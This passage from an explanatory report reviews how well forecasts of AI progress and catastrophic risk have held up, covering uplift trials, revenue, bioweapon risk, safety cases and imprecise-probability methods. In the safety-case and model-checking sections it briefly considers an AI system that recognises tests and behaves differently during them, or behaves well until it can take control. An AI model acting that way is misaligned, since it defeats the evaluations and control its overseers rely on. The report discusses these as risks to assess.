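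A 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra went wrong mainly by underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. She estimated when training human-level AI would become affordable, using comparisons with the human brain to guess how much computation it would take. A reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. After four years, training is about three times as efficient at the first rate and about 81 times as efficient at the second.

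Cotra's estimate came mostly from one study of an old image-recognition task on which rapid progress had already ended. She had said she was least sure of this input. She finished third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey, so choosing a more skilled expert would probably not have prevented the error.

### Do people work faster with AI?

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI.

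The programmers in the study were as well placed as anyone to judge the work, but even afterwards they believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, when it had actually slowed them down. Estimates of uplift based on surveys of users, such as Anthropic's survey of its own staff, could be wrong in the same way.

The trial covered one kind of work with the tools of early 2025. Lifland and colleagues report that METR's later study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks these figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. The specialists had forecast a 38% cut in working time, which means working 1.6 times as fast. The effect therefore moved in the direction they had predicted, but the later figures still fell well short of their forecast, even with newer tools.

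*AI 2027* made the same kind of mistake. It was published before METR's first result, and the AI Futures Project has since said that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. At the end of 2025, the group thought uplift had only reached the scenario's starting level. The forecast therefore looks especially inaccurate on uplift, but much of the error was in the starting point rather than the predicted growth.

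Anthropic's staff surveys suggest much larger gains. According to Lifland and colleagues, the staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The team suspects that employees overestimate the effect, but argues that the growth rate would still be informative if the bias is steady. That may be right, but the programmers in METR's study were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, which is a reason to run at least one trial inside an AI company before using such surveys to extrapolate in a model.

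Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low, which is surprising if AI helps people less than they think. The AI Digest survey asked for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when revenue at the end of 2024 was actually about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had tripled the correct figure, the high end of the growth many had in mind, they would have forecast only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual result, the lowest share for any question in the survey.

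*AI 2027* did better here. It predicted $18 billion for the leading company at the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It predicted $55 billion for the end of 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI above $40 billion in August. Reuters reported that month, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If that report is correct, the forecast was too slow by about five months or more.

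AI can bring in high revenue even when its measured gains are small. METR's programmers would presumably have paid for a tool that they believed saved them a fifth of their time. Revenue also comes from many uses that nobody has tested in a trial. Revenue is a better measure of how widely people use AI than of how much it helps them, and a risk model should account for both use and benefit.

### Biological risk

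In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts and superforecasters about epidemics caused by people, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% per year. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI system matched a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

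Most of the experts did not expect an AI system to pass that test until after 2030. The institute, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025, within months of the survey. This is one of the clearest forecasting failures on record, because the experts were wrong by about five years on the condition they thought would make an epidemic five times as likely.

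The AI Digest respondents made a similar mistake. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did. Epoch AI concluded that the respondents had underestimated how much AI could help non-experts.

A 2026 trial by Hong and colleagues makes that conclusion less certain. They had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt a series of tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the AI models of mid-2025. The main measure was the share of people who completed the core sequence of tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the other group.

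Those percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. But a prediction that AI would turn a large share of beginners into capable virologists would have been wrong, at least for the models tested and over eight weeks.

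The experts had therefore underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test of laboratory knowledge, while the test appears to overstate how much AI helps a beginner do laboratory work. The first error would make a risk model's estimate too low, and the second would make it too high. An analyst who corrected only the first would adopt the 1.5% estimate, but the experts might have given a lower number if they had known the trial's result. It would make sense to ask them again and include the trial in the briefing.

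### Why nobody can yet score forecasts of large-scale harm

The questions about OpenAI's risk ratings are the closest thing to a scored forecast of danger. Besides answering the biological question, the respondents gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would, and both rose. The three forecasts together have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to show much. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

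OpenAI also decides what these ratings mean and when they change. It can raise one as a precaution before anybody is hurt, so the ratings don't measure harm. The forecasters were partly predicting the company's behaviour, and several said they expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risks.

SaferAI's cyberattack models predict damage in dollars, but the team had not compared those predictions with real losses when it published the models. Some of *AI 2027*'s most important claims are hard to grade because, as a reader of the *AI 2027* team's assessment pointed out, nobody can mark a statement such as "the model was aligned" as true or false until something goes badly wrong.

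The tournament gives no evidence that the people who forecast benchmarks best are also more reliable about catastrophes. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the research benchmarks as those who expected it later. More tournament questions will resolve in 2030, including some on deadly epidemics and the use of nuclear weapons, but participants mostly gave existential catastrophes a very low probability by then.

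Waiting to see whether a harm occurs is a very slow way to test forecasts of it. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%, it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

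## Can either approach give a probability for a catastrophe without precedent?

No AI system has caused human extinction or anything close to it, so there are no past cases to use for fitting a model or scoring experts' forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of this risk. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that nobody has been able to justify one for extinction by AI.

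### Why the estimates are hard to justify

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by having a good record. Car insurers rely on past events, and their choice of which drivers to count as similar might change the estimate by only about 20%. People have suggested comparing extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. None of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

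Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones because the same physics applies to both. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems would escape human control.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that being 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster come out ahead would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome.

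Those numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, so a tournament restricted to such events could be much smaller. Even that tournament would not work for very small risks, because the events would almost never happen. Its questions would also be about ordinary rare events, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that skill at forecasting those carries over to extinction.

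Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. They would trust the superforecasters more, but they think even 0.38% could be far too high.

They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to give the high end of their range, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who says 0% and is wrong. This argument is weaker. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by answering 5.05%, the average of the two. That is nearer the high end on a logarithmic scale, but it is also the correct probability given the forecaster's beliefs.

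Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, burdens the people who would have used them. They think the government owes those people an explanation, and that a probability estimate based on intuition doesn't provide one. They would still let governments use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects.

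### Can a government avoid the question?

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would prevent a $100 trillion catastrophe (both figures are invented). A government that compares expected costs and rejects the safeguard is acting as if the probability of the catastrophe were below one in 10,000, even if nobody has written that number down.

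Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this gives only a threshold and doesn't show whether the risk is above or below it. But both of the tournament's medians are far above one in 10,000, so this government would not have to choose between them.

Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The Shuttle flew 135 missions and lost two crews, so the engineers' rough judgement was much closer to the actual rate. However, the engineers had built and studied the Shuttle, and nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligent AI.

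Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, also defends using probabilities for rare and unique events in policy. She works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a stake in the answer.

Another reply is that ignorance about the risk counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. Aryeh Englander objected in a comment on their essay that nobody can be confident of this if the risk is hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and Englander asked whether those policies should also have to be adequate if the risk is high. Better reporting of AI incidents might meet both requirements. A long pause in AI development would be very damaging if the risk is negligible and might be essential if it is high, so a government considering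 one has to estimate the risk.

Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. Price puts it on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring an extinction risk is the worse mistake. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

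Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this kind of reasoning can turn into Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But this answer relies on those estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

A second commenter on the essay pointed out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. Analysts can estimate the risk from an asteroid that nobody tries to deflect. AI has no equivalent baseline, because companies already make their systems more controllable to sell them. Asking experts for probabilities under two policies, as Saeri and colleagues did in their Delphi study, partly solves this problem if the policies are specific enough for everyone to imagine the same ones.

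### When the argument may be wrong

A formal model can give a very small probability for an event that has never happened. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such a number at face value. It is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind the number is sound. Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. The full probability is:

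$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if it is. The total is:

$$0.000001\times0.99+0.001\times0.01\approx0.000011$$

The risk is about 11 in a million, and 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the model is flawed. If the modellers refined their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would fall only to 10 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw instead would lower the total to 6 in a million, so the modellers should spend their time looking for mistakes.

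Estimating the chance of a flaw also requires judgement. Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of scientific papers as a rough guide. One analysis of medical research estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The true rate of serious errors is probably higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues try to make the judgement easier by dividing an argument into its theory, model and calculations, and asking how likely each is to be adequate. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the theory of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

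The formula can be applied to a safety analysis for an American particle collider, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

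The argument turned out to be flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to notice if the Earth had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out five years after the collider started running. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument does not always mean the risk is higher.

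The problem is most obvious when the stated probability is extremely small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a risk below $10^{-40}$. When an estimate is that small, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. In the worked example, the figure of one in a thousand was a guess. If the risk if the model is flawed were instead one in a hundred, the total would be about 101 in a million. The formula can therefore show that a tiny estimate is not credible, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

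The formula has a less predictable effect on larger estimates. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Carlsmith's argument for his 5% estimate is flawed. The total risk would be 3% if the risk given a flawed argument were 1%, and 12.5% if it were 20%. The formula's most obvious use in AI is therefore to check claims that a system is almost certainly safe.

*What are the odds?* (2025) names two sources of error that affect any estimate of AI catastrophe: option uncertainty, about what our choices would lead to, and state-space uncertainty, about whether we have thought of every situation that could arise. Kaplan and Garrick tried to allow for state-space uncertainty with their "other" category.

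### How much confidence does a safety case need?

Developers may present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true, and the developer is 99% confident in each, the overall confidence is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%.

If a safety case has a 10% chance of being flawed, the system's chance of causing a catastrophe may be much lower, because most flaws may be harmless. If one flawed safety case in a thousand led to a catastrophe, the risk from possible flaws would be about one in 10,000. To reduce that risk to one in a million, the developer would have to be 99.99% confident in each claim.

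Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did a similar calculation in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but reaching 95% confidence in all of them together required 99.3% confidence in each.

Some claims in the case are forecasts of how people will behave. One is that the developer will take the AI system offline within a day of discovering that it is no longer safe. An expert would have to judge whether executives would follow an expensive emergency procedure under pressure, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of that. Another part of the case is the inference that an AI-assisted attack won't cause more than $1 billion of damage within a week of its detection, since no new type of attack has done so before. This assumes that AI will not break the historical pattern.

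Barrett and colleagues propose getting these probabilities from a Delphi study in which the experts are 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answer for up to five rounds, stopping early if they roughly agree. Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no Metaculus questions with known answers. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus users had.

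A panel that avoids extreme probabilities will rarely say 99.3%, even when that figure is justified. A test of 100 questions is also too small to check such high confidence, because a source that is right only 97% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering all 100 correctly. The method might still help a developer find the weakest claims, and Barrett and colleagues report that trying to estimate confidence can improve a safety case even when the numbers are doubtful. They also want people from outside the company to look for flaws.

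Developers can rely less on any one argument by supporting the same conclusion in several ways. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Mangano took this approach in an analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, arguing first that any tiny black holes would quickly evaporate, and second that if they didn't, cosmic rays should already have created similar ones and destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

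An AI developer might argue both that its system can't carry out a serious cyberattack and that its safeguards would prevent one. But these arguments could share a flaw, for example if the system recognised the tests and behaved differently during them. If each argument had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of both failing would be 1% if their flaws were unrelated, but 5% if the safeguards argument failed half the time when the other one did.

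### Comparing methods for existential risks

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on threats such as asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. Some 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. This included every source on AI. Beard and colleagues rated ten methods, including these:

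| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models and extrapolation | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
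| Weighting experts by performance or reputation | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar procedures | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The ratings are informal and do not show how accurate each method would be for AI. Adapting a large model works for pandemics because epidemiologists already have one, but no similar model exists for loss of control. Bayesian networks can be built for any risk, but Beard and colleagues warn that the modeller's starting probabilities can strongly affect the results when evidence is scarce.

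Beard and colleagues found that two sets of researchers had used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from laboratory research on influenza, and that their results differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Beard and colleagues also gave performance weighting a low rating, partly because seed questions can't test skill at predicting unprecedented events.

They recommended structured elicitation, especially for AI, and gave an example of how it can help. David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people, and they tended to reject the idea. When he then asked for a fundamental reason why it couldn't happen, and what properties such a disease would need, most gave useful and fairly consistent answers. One still thought it was impossible, but explained that public health measures would always be enough to stop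 it. Other experts can check that reason against past epidemics, although the group's agreement doesn't show that its estimates were right.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to Beard and colleagues in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020) that the methods they rated highly for quality were generally the hardest to use. He also argued that quantifying a risk matters only when it could change a decision. For example, if an action reduces the risk and has no disadvantages, decision-makers don't need to know how large the risk is.

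Baum added that the probability depends on how severe an event must be to count. Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths as a catastrophe, while the 2022 tournament also included questions about extinction. An analyst can separate the chance of a disaster from the chance that it becomes severe enough to count. Using invented figures, a 5% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic and a 1% chance that such a pandemic destroys civilisation give a combined risk of 0.05%. Past outbreaks provide some evidence for the first number, but there has never been a global collapse from which to estimate the second.

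In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accepted that better methods tend to be harder to use, but thought the field could easily improve both quality and ease of use. For example, a researcher can state how uncertain an estimate is and explain the reasons for it with little extra work.

Ord and colleagues suggest another check, which is whether a model also predicts smaller disasters correctly. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% yearly chance of an AI incident costing more than $100 billion, and predicts that incidents a hundredth of that size are 100 times as frequent. The chance of an incident costing more than $1 billion should then be about 10% each year. If so, twenty years without one would have only a 12% chance, so such a run would be a reason to doubt the model. The check works for fraud or cyberattacks, where large losses resemble small ones. It would fail for an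 AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control, because there would be no small disasters to count.

### Belief and plausibility

A single probability does not show how much evidence supports it. Tonn and Stiefel (2013) evaluated a way of estimating extinction risk with imprecise probabilities, which don't have to add up to 100%. In an example from Beard and colleagues, evidence about human adaptability might give 30% support to the view that humanity will survive the next thousand years and 10% to the view that it won't. The remaining 60% is assigned to neither view because the evidence doesn't settle the question.

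Lohn proposes a similar approach for AI. An expert gives three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$), and ignorance ($I$). Belief in the catastrophe is $C$, the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is $1-N$, one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

He illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden sides might have stars too. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3. Lohn calculates probability in the same way:

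$$p=\frac{C}{C+N}$$

An expert who says there is a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe could mean either $[0.25,\,0.75,\,0]$ or $[0.001,\,0.003,\,0.996]$. In the first triplet, belief and plausibility are both 25%, and the expert claims to have all the relevant evidence. In the second, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%, because the expert has almost no evidence either way.

Lohn uses this to reinterpret the 250-fold gap between sceptical and concerned forecasters. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from $[0.0005,\,0.4995,\,0.5]$ and the concerned group's 25% from $[0.0005,\,0.0015,\,0.998]$. Both groups would then see equally weak evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against one. This is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody asked the forecasters for triplets. Lohn thinks the concerned group probably had a higher belief in catastrophe, given the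 arguments its members found persuasive.

His formula can give strange results. If an expert has slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, $[0.01,\,0,\,0.99]$, the formula gives a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give a more sensible 50.5%, but it would also turn $[0.001,\,0.003,\,0.996]$ into 49.9% instead of 25%. The two triplets for 25% therefore give the same probability only under Lohn's formula.

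Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. Lohn combined his two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%. Neither expert assigned anything to ignorance, so belief and plausibility were equal. Another rule, which counts disagreement as ignorance, gives the same pair a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If the experts' remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance instead of certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule is an important weakness. He also accepts that experts might estimate belief and plausibility less accurately than probability, since they have had less practice. He recommends the method mainly for communicating what experts do and don't know.

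A government still has to turn the two numbers into a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe costing $100 billion, so it is worth buying if the probability is above 1%. The expert with $[0.25,\,0.75,\,0]$ would recommend it. With $[0.001,\,0.003,\,0.996]$, the safeguard is worth $100 million if the government uses belief, but $99.7 billion if it uses plausibility. The government could take a weighted average of the two, but it would have to choose the weights, and a 1% weight on plausibility would be enough to justify the purchase.

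Relying only on plausibility would not work either, because it could justify almost any precaution against a poorly understood risk. A precaution could also plausibly cause a catastrophe, for example if strict rules in one country moved AI development to a less careful one. A government that considered only plausibility could find taking the precaution almost as alarming as not taking it.

The triplets are more helpful when the government can wait and pay for research. Someone who gives $[0.25,\,0.75,\,0]$ thinks there is nothing left to learn, so research would waste money. With $[0.001,\,0.003,\,0.996]$, almost everything is still unknown, and a good study could change the decision. An expert could make the same distinction with a peaked or a flat curve, as in the earlier coin example. Lohn objects that the expert would then have to choose a shape for the distribution, which the evidence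 rarely justifies.
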